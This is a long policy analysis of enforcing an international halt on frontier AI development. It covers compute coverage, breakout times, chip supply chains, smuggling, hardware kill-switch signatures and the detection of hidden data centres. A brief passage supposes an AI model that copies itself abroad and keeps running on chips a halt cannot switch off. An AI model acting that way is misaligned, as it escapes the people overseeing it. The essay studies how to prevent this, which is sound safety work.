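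The total is much larger now. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the past year, which suggests roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, as Google TPUs. The table shows how long a 10^26 FLOP run would take if one project held all the compute the halt missed.

| Coverage | Chips left, end of 2025 | Time for the run | Chips left, end of 2026 | Time for the run |
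|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 million | 1.5 days | 5 million | 14 hours |
| 99% | 200,000 | 15 days | 500,000 | 6 days |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 146 days | 50,000 | 58 days |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 4 years | 5,000 | 1.6 years |

A halt that covers a fixed percentage of the world's compute protects less each year, because the uncovered amount grows as the world builds more chips. To make a 10^26 FLOP run take at least a year, a halt has to leave any single project with no more than about 8,000 H100-equivalents. That was 0.04% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and is about 0.016% now.

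These times could be overestimates because they are based on the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, which the MIRI draft also uses to define H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the speed with 8-bit numbers instead, because major AI laboratories now widely train with them. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so a project that trained with them might need only half the time. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training when they estimate training times.

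However, building a frontier model also takes many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A project with 200,000 chips would have about as much compute as OpenAI did in mid-2024. It could do the 10^26 FLOP run in two weeks, but would need much longer to work out what to run, unless it had someone else's training recipe.

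The bigger uncertainty is how much computation superintelligence requires. Grok 4 was trained with 5×10^26 FLOP and is not superintelligent. If superintelligence requires 10^28 FLOP with current methods, 200,000 chips would need four years, and Buterin's 99% would be enough to prevent it for a while. If better methods have already reduced the requirement to 10^25 FLOP, the same chips would need a day and a half.

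Because of this uncertainty, MIRI sets a low limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents could reach that in 117 days. A hundred chips are about 0.0002% of the world's total, so a halt would need 99.9998% coverage to rule out even one such cluster. The MIRI draft therefore limits the size of each unmonitored cluster instead of setting a coverage target.

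Their timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring follows the same arithmetic:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors would reach each size of cluster at about the time a cluster of that size could first break the limit. Most of the world's compute would come under monitoring in the first days, because most chips are in large clusters. The remaining two years of work would add little to the percentage of compute covered.

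### Scattered chips are not one cluster

The 15-day figure assumes that all 200,000 chips work together. The last 1% might be scattered across thousands of universities, offices and small data centres, with no common owner. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If slow connections cut utilisation from 40% to 4%, the 200,000 scattered chips would need 146 days, as long as 20,000 well-connected ones.

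When the aim is to prevent training, the most important measure is the size of the largest group of chips that one project can connect, which could be a small part of the compute the halt misses. A halt that missed 1% of the world's compute, spread across small clusters, would be much safer than one that missed a single large data centre.

But a holdout government could buy or seize the scattered chips on its territory and put them in one building. Engineers might also learn to train AI models over slower connections, so the MIRI draft bans research on distributed training that would allow superintelligence to be built outside monitored sites. It also treats chips in different places as one cluster if they are networked to work on the same job.

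Scattering the remaining chips gives little protection against an AI that already exists. Its copies could run in many places at once without exchanging much data, so every chip that can hold a copy matters. Buterin's aim therefore depends on the total compute that remains, while MIRI's depends on the largest connected part of it.

Which chips stay on also matters. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips can apparently run more agents per H100-equivalent than older ones. A halt that left the newest 10% of compute on would therefore reduce the number of copies an AI could run by less than a factor of ten.

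### How better algorithms shorten a halt

The times above assume today's algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given model falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how long various projects would need to match today's 10^26 FLOP run if that trend continued and they got no new chips.

| Chips in one project | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
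|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 15 days | 5 days | 1.6 days | 4 hours |
| 20,000 | 146 days | 49 days | 16 days | 1.8 days |
| 2,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months | 18 days |
| 200 | 40 years | 13 years | 4.4 years | 6 months |

Two years of algorithmic progress undo almost all the benefit of raising coverage from 99% to 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the compute left outside the halt adds about 25 months of delay. If the computation needed fell tenfold a year, which is well within the range of estimates that Barnett collected, the same cut would add only a year.

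A small project may finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms. With 890 chips, a run started today would take nine years. If the project waited two years, the run would take one year and finish six years sooner. Inspectors who found its chips idle could therefore infer little about its plans.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress. A discovery of that size during a halt could make a harmless amount of residual compute dangerous with little warning. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OLMo 3.1 Think achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This is weaker evidence about training, because a smaller model doesn't necessarily take proportionally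 less computation to train, and OLMo may do worse on other tasks.

AI progress would probably slow in a halt, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and most of it would be switched off or under inspection. A holdout's rate of progress would depend on how many chips and researchers it had, and on how well its existing AI could help those researchers.

Buterin's numbers are reasonably consistent. If algorithms improve threefold per year, they would cancel a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four, and he wants a pause of only one to two years. MIRI's halt could last decades, and no level of coverage could sustain it that long by itself. After ten years of threefold annual improvement, a single H100 could match today's 10^26 FLOP run in about 50 days. A halt of that length also has to stop or greatly slow research on algorithms, as the MIRI draft tries to do.

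### Where the chips are and who owns them

"A country's chips" can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies rent from others.

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. In its May 2025 data on clusters, Epoch AI put the American share at about three-quarters of total performance and China's at 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in this data as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's newer chip-imports database, last updated in November 2026, uses customs records and figures for domestic production. It suggests that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The methods differ, so the lower Chinese figure doesn't necessarily mean China's share fell.

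China's share is similar when measured by chip ownership. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects computing capacity by region, puts it at about 11%, based on Epoch AI's data on chip owners. But the forecast measures the share in gigawatts of electrical power, which overstates the computing capacity of inefficient chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's data centres averaged about 1.1 at the end of 2025.

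Smuggling makes China's total harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. China legally bought or domestically produced roughly 1.2 million more. Its total was therefore probably between 1.5 and 2.8 million, or 7 to 14% of world sales. That range spans 1.3 million chips, more than six times the 200,000 that a 99% halt would have left running at the time, so nobody could have certified 99% coverage from these estimates.

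The compute located in a country and the compute its companies own can differ more elsewhere than they do for China. The Emirati company G42 and several American companies plan a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that it could hold 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The US government could order the American companies to stop using their chips there. But the Emirati government controls the land and the power supply, and if it refused to join a halt, it could seize the chips and keep them running. Location is therefore a better guide than ownership to how much compute a holdout could use. Ownership is more useful for working out which companies a member government can order to stop.

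Renting complicates this further, because a Chinese company can train a model in a foreign data centre without owning or importing chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules that require American suppliers to verify their customers' identities, so that Washington can see how companies get around its existing controls. In a halt, renters would lose access to this compute once the host country joined, whether or not their own government did.

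A site much smaller than the largest data centre can still have enough compute for a large training run. Epoch AI puts the Horinger site's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates this capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in about 36 days if Huawei could link all the buildings and reach 40% utilisation. The newest building alone, with about 40,000 H100-equivalents, would need 73 days. The site had only 19,000 in mid-2025, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 in early 2028.

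Other countries have less compute at present. The Carnegie Endowment found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than a single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic. But the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil have announced very large projects totalling almost 24 gigawatts. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold about 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade.

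If that happens, Buterin's allowance for small countries will become harder to keep. One planned site in India could hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is more than 2% of today's world total, so a halt that left out this site could not reach 99%.

### Four possible coalitions

The import data allow a rough calculation of how much compute different coalitions would cover. The table assumes 50 million H100-equivalents worldwide, with 72% in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. It also assumes that American allies hold half of that 18%, which is only a guess, and that each coalition stops every chip on its members' territory.

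| Who halts | Coverage | Reduction in world compute | Residual compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | 3.6-fold | 14 million, including 5 million in China |
| United States and allies | 81% | 5-fold | 9.5 million, including 5 million in China |
| United States and China | 82% | 5.6-fold | 9 million, in many countries |
| Everyone except China | 90% | 10-fold | 5 million, all in China |

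Coverage could be somewhat higher in the first three rows if Washington also ordered American companies to switch off their chips abroad.

Only a coalition of every country except China reaches Buterin's minimum of 90%, and only barely. If China's true share is 14%, coverage falls to 86%. A 99% cut would need the United States, China and nearly everyone else. A smaller coalition might still succeed in an emergency if it controlled the right chips. If an American company lost control of a model that was running only in American data centres, the United States could switch off all the hardware the model was using without any other country's consent. If the model had already copied itself abroad, the same order would leave as many as 14 million chips that it could run on.

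None of the four coalitions would prevent a 10^26 FLOP run. China's 5 million chips could do one in 14 hours if they were all connected, and even the Horinger site could do one in a little over a month. A halt by the United States and China would be more effective than one by everyone except China, even though it covers 82% of compute rather than 90%, because it stops the two countries that do most frontier development. Leaving China out would let the second-ranked country continue, with its chips under one government. The 9 million chips outside a US-China halt are spread across countries that would first have to gather enough of them in one place, hire the researchers and catch up.

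### When a partial halt is worth its cost

A halt that can't prevent superintelligence may still delay it. Suppose the largest project outside the halt has a tenth of the compute that the leading project had when it stopped. If each year its compute grows by a factor of 2.6, as the world's has recently, and its algorithms improve threefold, its effective compute grows by a factor of about 7.8 a year, and it closes the gap in about 13 months. If it can't get more chips and has only better algorithms to rely on, catching up takes about 25 months.

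This method can be checked against the real gap between the leading American and Chinese laboratories. Parrack estimates that their compute differs by a factor of about 3.5, which by this method implies a lag of about seven months. That matches the average lag Epoch AI has found since 2023. The match may be a coincidence, since the method leaves out distillation and differences in skill, but it suggests the method isn't wildly wrong.

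By this reckoning, an American halt alone would gain little time. Adding allies would deny American developers the nearest places to move to, but how much time the halt gained would still depend on China. A halt by everyone except China has the same problem, unless its members also cut off China's chip supply. A joint American and Chinese halt would stop both leaders. Scher and colleagues estimate that someone else would then need a couple of years to catch up, which makes this option the most worthwhile of the four.

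The value of these delays depends on what people do with the time. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" could accomplish as much as a hundred years of complacent work. On the scale used earlier, where a catastrophe is a loss of 9, a halt whose members lose 0.2 in AI services is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. A year or two of serious safety research might lower it that much. But a partial halt could raise the risk if only the careful developers stopped.

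How much members sacrifice depends heavily on the kind of halt. They could accept a ban on training in return for a modest delay, because they would keep their existing AI services. A full shutdown makes sense in a short emergency when members control most of the chips that the dangerous AI is using, but it would be a very large sacrifice for the 13 months gained in the example above.

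## Cutting off a holdout's chips

By the method used above, a holdout with a tenth of the leader's compute takes about a year longer to catch up if it can't get more chips. A coalition would gain more time if it could also shut down chips it had already sold, which is the purpose of Buterin's weekly authorisation.

### Who could stop the supply

The supply chain for AI chips is extremely narrow, according to MIRI. An American company, usually Nvidia, designs the chip. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, in only a couple of plants. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Three companies dominate the HBM market.

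| Link | Main companies | Governments that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American firms | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States, acting together |

Making a chip requires every link in the supply chain, so the United States, Taiwan or the Netherlands could each, acting alone, do great damage to a holdout's supply. A Dutch ban on selling chipmaking machines would work slowly, because it would stop new factories but leave existing machines running. MIRI expects that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no outside country could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

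Cutting off chips would be much less effective if the United States were the holdout. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could refuse to supply it, but they depend on it for their security, and most of the world's AI chips are already there.

### How long the old chips last

MIRI expects a holdout's stock of chips to shrink gradually as they break down and become obsolete, but doesn't estimate how fast. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. If they retired equipment evenly over that time, they would lose 17 to 20% of it a year. But the five or six years are an estimate of commercial life, and a holdout that couldn't buy replacements would keep its chips until they failed.

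Physical failure seems to be slower. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of the chips per year. Many such faults are repairable, so the true rate was probably lower.

China is the holdout with the most chips. ChinaTalk has published two estimates of its compute, 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting chips and 2.8 million from counting the work they do. The first includes Western cloud services, which a halt could cut off. A tenth of the world's compute, the share used in the coalition table above, would be about 5 million by now. The attrition table starts from 2.8 million and shows how long attrition would take to reduce that to 8,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a year.

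| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Time until 8,000 are left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 million | 114 years |
| 10% | 1.7 million | 56 years |
| 20% | 920,000 | 26 years |
| 50% | 88,000 | 8 years |

Better algorithms would more than make up for the losses. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, a country that lost 20% of its chips annually could still have about 80 times its original effective training compute after five years. The country would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year to cancel that improvement. Attrition can therefore support a halt only if research on algorithms also slows sharply.

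Obsolescence makes chips uncompetitive without making them slower. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A country that got no new chips would soon struggle to sell AI services at a competitive price, but its old chips could train the same models as before. People also still buy old designs. The A100, which dates from 2020, made up about 17% to 33% of the chips smuggled into China in 2024, depending on the estimate.

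### What China can make for itself

Most holdouts couldn't produce AI chips. China can, and Epoch AI estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will make 1.5 million in 2026. Those chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2% of American production.

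The absolute number matters more for a halt, and 880,000 H100-equivalents are more than the largest data centre in the world held in May 2026. If Huawei could connect them all and they reached 40% of their rated speed, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a little over three days.

However, Huawei still depends on foreign parts. Memory limits its production more than anything else does, and Epoch AI's estimate breaks down by where the memory comes from:

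| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | A Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A third of the year's chips thus rely on foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out this year. Without any foreign memory, Huawei would have about 990,000 chips, each roughly half as fast as an H100. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of running a model that needs the least memory speed, so it is poorly suited to training. That leaves the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM for training, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents. In theory they could still do the 10^26 FLOP run in 24 days, but they would take longer in practice because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently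 than Nvidia's does.

Lithography will hold China back for longer than memory will. Without ASML's best machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, packs about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements for those machines until after 2030. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Cutting off supplies could therefore keep China's output low for several years, but it would help much less with a halt that has to last for decades, and it wouldn't affect the chips China already has.

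### Smuggling

China has also obtained many chips despite American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about as many as xAI, a leading American developer, owned at the time.

The largest known cases involved companies that could order thousands of servers at a time. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which allegedly sent most of them on to China. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may have an innocent explanation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* lists a criminal investigation but no charges as of December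 1, 2026.

Customs data also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Nobody knows how much smuggling leaves no such trace. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of it, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

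A coalition would have to stop nearly 99% of the chip smuggling that succeeded in 2024 and 2025 to keep a holdout below 8,000 new chips over two years. MIRI's agreement would make this easier, because every new chip would go to a monitored site, whereas smugglers in those years had millions of newly sold chips to divert. But the governments along the smuggling route would have to help each other. Singapore asked the US for help with its Megaspeed inquiry in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". Selling the chips isn't illegal inside China. A holdout government could go further and organise the purchases itself, using diplomats and intelligence officers instead of brokers.

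The governments that control the chip supply also have to want the controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. A halt that relied on the United States to deny chips to holdouts could weaken in the same way whenever a president preferred the revenue from selling them.

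### One signature for every chip

The other way to cut off a holdout's chips is to build a lock into the hardware. In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes that manufacturers put a trusted component into every industrial-scale AI chip or server. The component would let the hardware keep running only if it received three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it, so the hardware could verify the signatures no matter who delivered them.

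The signatures would be the same for every device. In the simplest version, each body would sign just the date, with no serial number or owner's name, so any chip in the world could use that week's three signatures. To start a halt, one body would withhold its signature, and all the locked hardware would stop within a week.

The one remaining way to cheat is for the three bodies to sign in secret and give the signatures to a single army, whose chips would run while everyone else's stopped. As an optional remedy, Buterin suggests making the hardware require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can secretly alter. An army could then use the signatures only if everyone else could too.

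Buterin worries about military exemptions because he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence. If a halt were only a legal order, each defence ministry could ask to keep a few data centres running, citing its rival's exemption. With the lock, a government that wanted to keep its military chips on would have to let its rival's run as well.

That would change the game between two states described earlier, in which the temptation was to run alone. If all their chips had the lock, neither could run alone, leaving only a mutual halt or a mutual race. States in a prisoner's dilemma would then choose the halt, as would the sceptical government that put the risk at 2%, and only a state in deadlock would still prefer the race.

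Other designs give this up in exchange for flexibility. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) collects several kinds of hardware limit, including caps on the number of operations, licences that a chip needs to work, and restrictions on which chips can connect to each other. Its system would let authorised users run clusters above the threshold. That would be useful for a hospital or a safety laboratory, but somebody would have to decide who was authorised, and a defence ministry would be among the first to apply.

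### Where the lock fails

No AI chip in use today has such a lock, and nobody could add a tamper-resistant component to the tens of millions already sold. Suppose every industrial chip sold from January 2027 had one, and world compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year. Unlocked chips would still provide 10% of world compute in mid-2029 and 1% in late 2031. Buterin aims to cut compute by 90 to 99%. The locks would make a 90% cut possible after about two and a half years and a 99% cut after about five. Both would take longer if the world built fewer chips, as many advocates of a halt want.

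A holdout that makes its own chips can leave the lock out, as China could with Huawei's.

Owners can also tamper with the chips they have. A government could give its engineers months to remove or bypass the component, and once they found a method, they could repeat it on thousands of chips. Buterin would check for this with random inspections, but a holdout wouldn't admit the inspectors. A holdout could also steal all three secret keys, but it couldn't use them unnoticed if it had to publish the forged signatures. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that hardware modifications in particular aren't ready to deploy.

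Because all three bodies have to sign, a government that captured one of them could stop most of the world's AI, or threaten to. A body could also refuse to resume signing after the emergency had passed. If each body accidentally failed to sign one week in a thousand, the world's industrial AI would shut down about once every six years. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make accidental shutdowns rarer, but it would let a government that controlled two bodies keep the chips running through an emergency.

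Finally, some states wouldn't buy locked chips. A country that relied on them for its banks or its army would be trusting foreign officials to renew them every week. China has already turned down American chips. After Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. A lock would give China another reason to buy from Huawei and raise the price of unlocked chips on the black market.

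The scheme therefore works best against states that have few chips now, can't make their own and accept the lock before they think of leaving. It works poorly against a government that already plans to hold out.

### Location checks in the United States

The hardware mechanism closest to becoming law is much more modest. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether they had been diverted to a forbidden country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose among methods including on-site audits, company statements and signals from the chip itself.

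Negotiators are considering adding the bill, along with two others on chip exports, to the annual defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a set of such measures. None of them was law at that point.

The signal method measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a message from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip that hasn't been moved look too distant, but a smuggled chip can't seem closer than it is unless someone has copied its key to another device.

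In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

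*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that location checks are affordable, though their cost is "non-trivial". It recommends using signals for routine checks and physical inspections to follow up leads, with a trusted third party running the servers. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Rehman, who has no legal background, makes the fair point that the bill calls the inspections "periodic", and an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand.

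Location checks would support a halt mainly by helping prevent smuggling to a holdout. They show where a chip is, but not what it is computing, and they can't switch it off. A defector training a forbidden model in its own approved data centre would pass every check. If a smuggled chip stopped replying, the regulator would know it was missing but not where it had gone.

### Equal limits and one-sided controls

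The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States, so American data centres would be exempt. Buterin objects to export controls in general because, he writes, they inherently rest on trusting one's own side and not the other. He also rejects the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept a cap on its hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power, and that any limits should bind everyone equally.

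The clear advantage of export controls is that a government can impose them without anyone's agreement. Every chip they keep out of China is also one fewer to find there during a later halt. But governments have to keep closing loopholes in the controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the department's November 16 rule as one such attempt. The controls also encourage China to build a supply chain that would let it do without foreign chips, and they use up goodwill that a halt would need. When Congress moved in July to put the three chip measures into the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

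However, the same rules would still leave the two countries in unequal positions. If every chip stopped tomorrow, the United States would still own about seven times as many as China, and would have the same advantage when the chips restarted. Chinese officials might see the weekly signature as another way to freeze the American lead, particularly if they had no influence over the three bodies.

A trade could combine the two approaches. The United States could relax its export controls for chips that carried the lock, which would give China more computing power and let the three bodies stop those chips in an emergency. Washington has already agreed to sell H200s, so it would give up less than it seems. China would have little reason to accept unless American data centres installed the same lock.

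## Detecting secret computing in time

A member that plans to cheat on the halt can keep some of its chips running in secret. The other members have to find those chips early enough to act before the breakout time runs out. A project that needs three months is much harder to catch in time than an equally well-hidden one that needs three years.

### A simple model of detection

Suppose the other members have the same chance, h, of finding a secret project each month. The project then stays hidden for n months with probability (1−h)^n. If h is 10%, it has a 28% chance of lasting a year. If h is 30%, the chance is about 1%. Discovery takes 1/h months on average, which is ten months when h is 10% and a little over three when h is 30%.

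Suppose also that the defector gains g each month until it is discovered, then suffers a penalty C. Its expected gain before the penalty is g/h, so cheating leaves it worse off on average if C exceeds g/h. The penalty has to outweigh ten months of gains if h is 10%, and 50 months if h is 2%. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, reaches a similar conclusion in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She considers perfect verification impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences severe enough that complying is the rational choice.

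The formula suits a breach that brings steady gains, such as secretly selling AI services during a full shutdown. But a state racing to superintelligence expects most of its gain at the end, and it may expect to be too powerful by then for anyone to punish. If it needs n months to succeed and values winning at V, it gains V with probability (1−h)^n and otherwise loses C. The table shows how large C must be to deter it.

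| Breakout time | Chance of finishing unseen (h = 10%) | Penalty needed | Chance of finishing unseen (h = 30%) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 9 × V | 70% | 2.3 × V |
| 3 months | 73% | 2.7 × V | 34% | 0.5 × V |
| 12 months | 28% | 0.4 × V | 1.4% | 0.01 × V |
| 24 months | 8% | 0.09 × V | 0.02% | 0.0002 × V |

If h is 10%, the penalty has to be as bad as the catastrophe in the earlier examples when the breakout time is one month, but a fairly mild penalty is enough when it is two years. These figures are based on the assumption that victory is safe, so a defector that feared losing control of its AI would need less deterring.

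They also assume the other members can act on the day they find out. If responding takes three months, a project with a six-month breakout time has to stay hidden for only the first three. At h = 10%, that raises its chance of success from 53% to 73%.

The chance of discovery also differs between projects, and nobody knows in advance which kind they face. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, with a 30% monthly chance of discovery, and half are careful, with a 2% chance. After a year, about 40% of the projects would remain undiscovered, nearly all of them careful ones. If every project instead had the average monthly chance of 16%, only 12% would remain undiscovered.

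### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), MIRI's main report on verification, recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, whereas a covert data centre may be hard to find, and better distributed training methods could let many small sites work as one. Investigators would start from factory and sales records, locate each chip, and then keep it under observation.

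Sales records already account for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI could name the company that owned 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder but would still be missing about a million chips. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal which building they are in.

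A register works better for new chips than for old ones. If every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored site, investigators have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. Some governments may already be tracking chip shipments. The Decoder describes a Reuters report that American authorities hid GPS trackers in the packaging of some AI server shipments and inside the servers in others. The US government has not officially confirmed this.

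### Seeing a data centre from outside

Satellites can observe a country without its permission. They detect data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. It would normally need cooling towers or large water chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge.

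| Chips in one site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts or more | Very large cooling plant | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like a hospital's | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 80 years |

The sites that satellites miss are thus also the slowest, provided that they operate alone, algorithms don't improve much, and nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state using active concealment might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

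A larger site is easier to find but has to stay hidden for less time. If h, the monthly chance of detection, is 10%, a site with 10,000 chips has about a 36% chance of finishing the run unseen. A site with 100,000 chips finishes in a tenth of the time, so investigators would need about a 65% chance of detecting it each month to keep its chance of finishing unseen the same.

Electricity records could expose some disguised data centres, because data centres use power steadily day and night while most offices and shops don't. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so inspectors could plausibly check them all. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and cold stores, factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training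 from a climate simulation, and found no published rate of false alarms. If a test wrongly flagged even 1% of the data centres above 0.1 megawatts, inspectors would have 100 to 300 false leads. A defector with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records at all.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. They find that a satellite would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. The state could manage power and cooling, but it would struggle to make repairs. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on land, stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, and many common faults need a technician to unplug a part or clean a cable. Construction would also be conspicuous, because only perhaps 20 to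 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

A defector may not need a secret building if it can misuse its declared chips. Inspectors can count those chips, look for tampering and install cameras, and Scher and Thiergart say these inspections could begin immediately. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests inspections like those under the START nuclear treaties.

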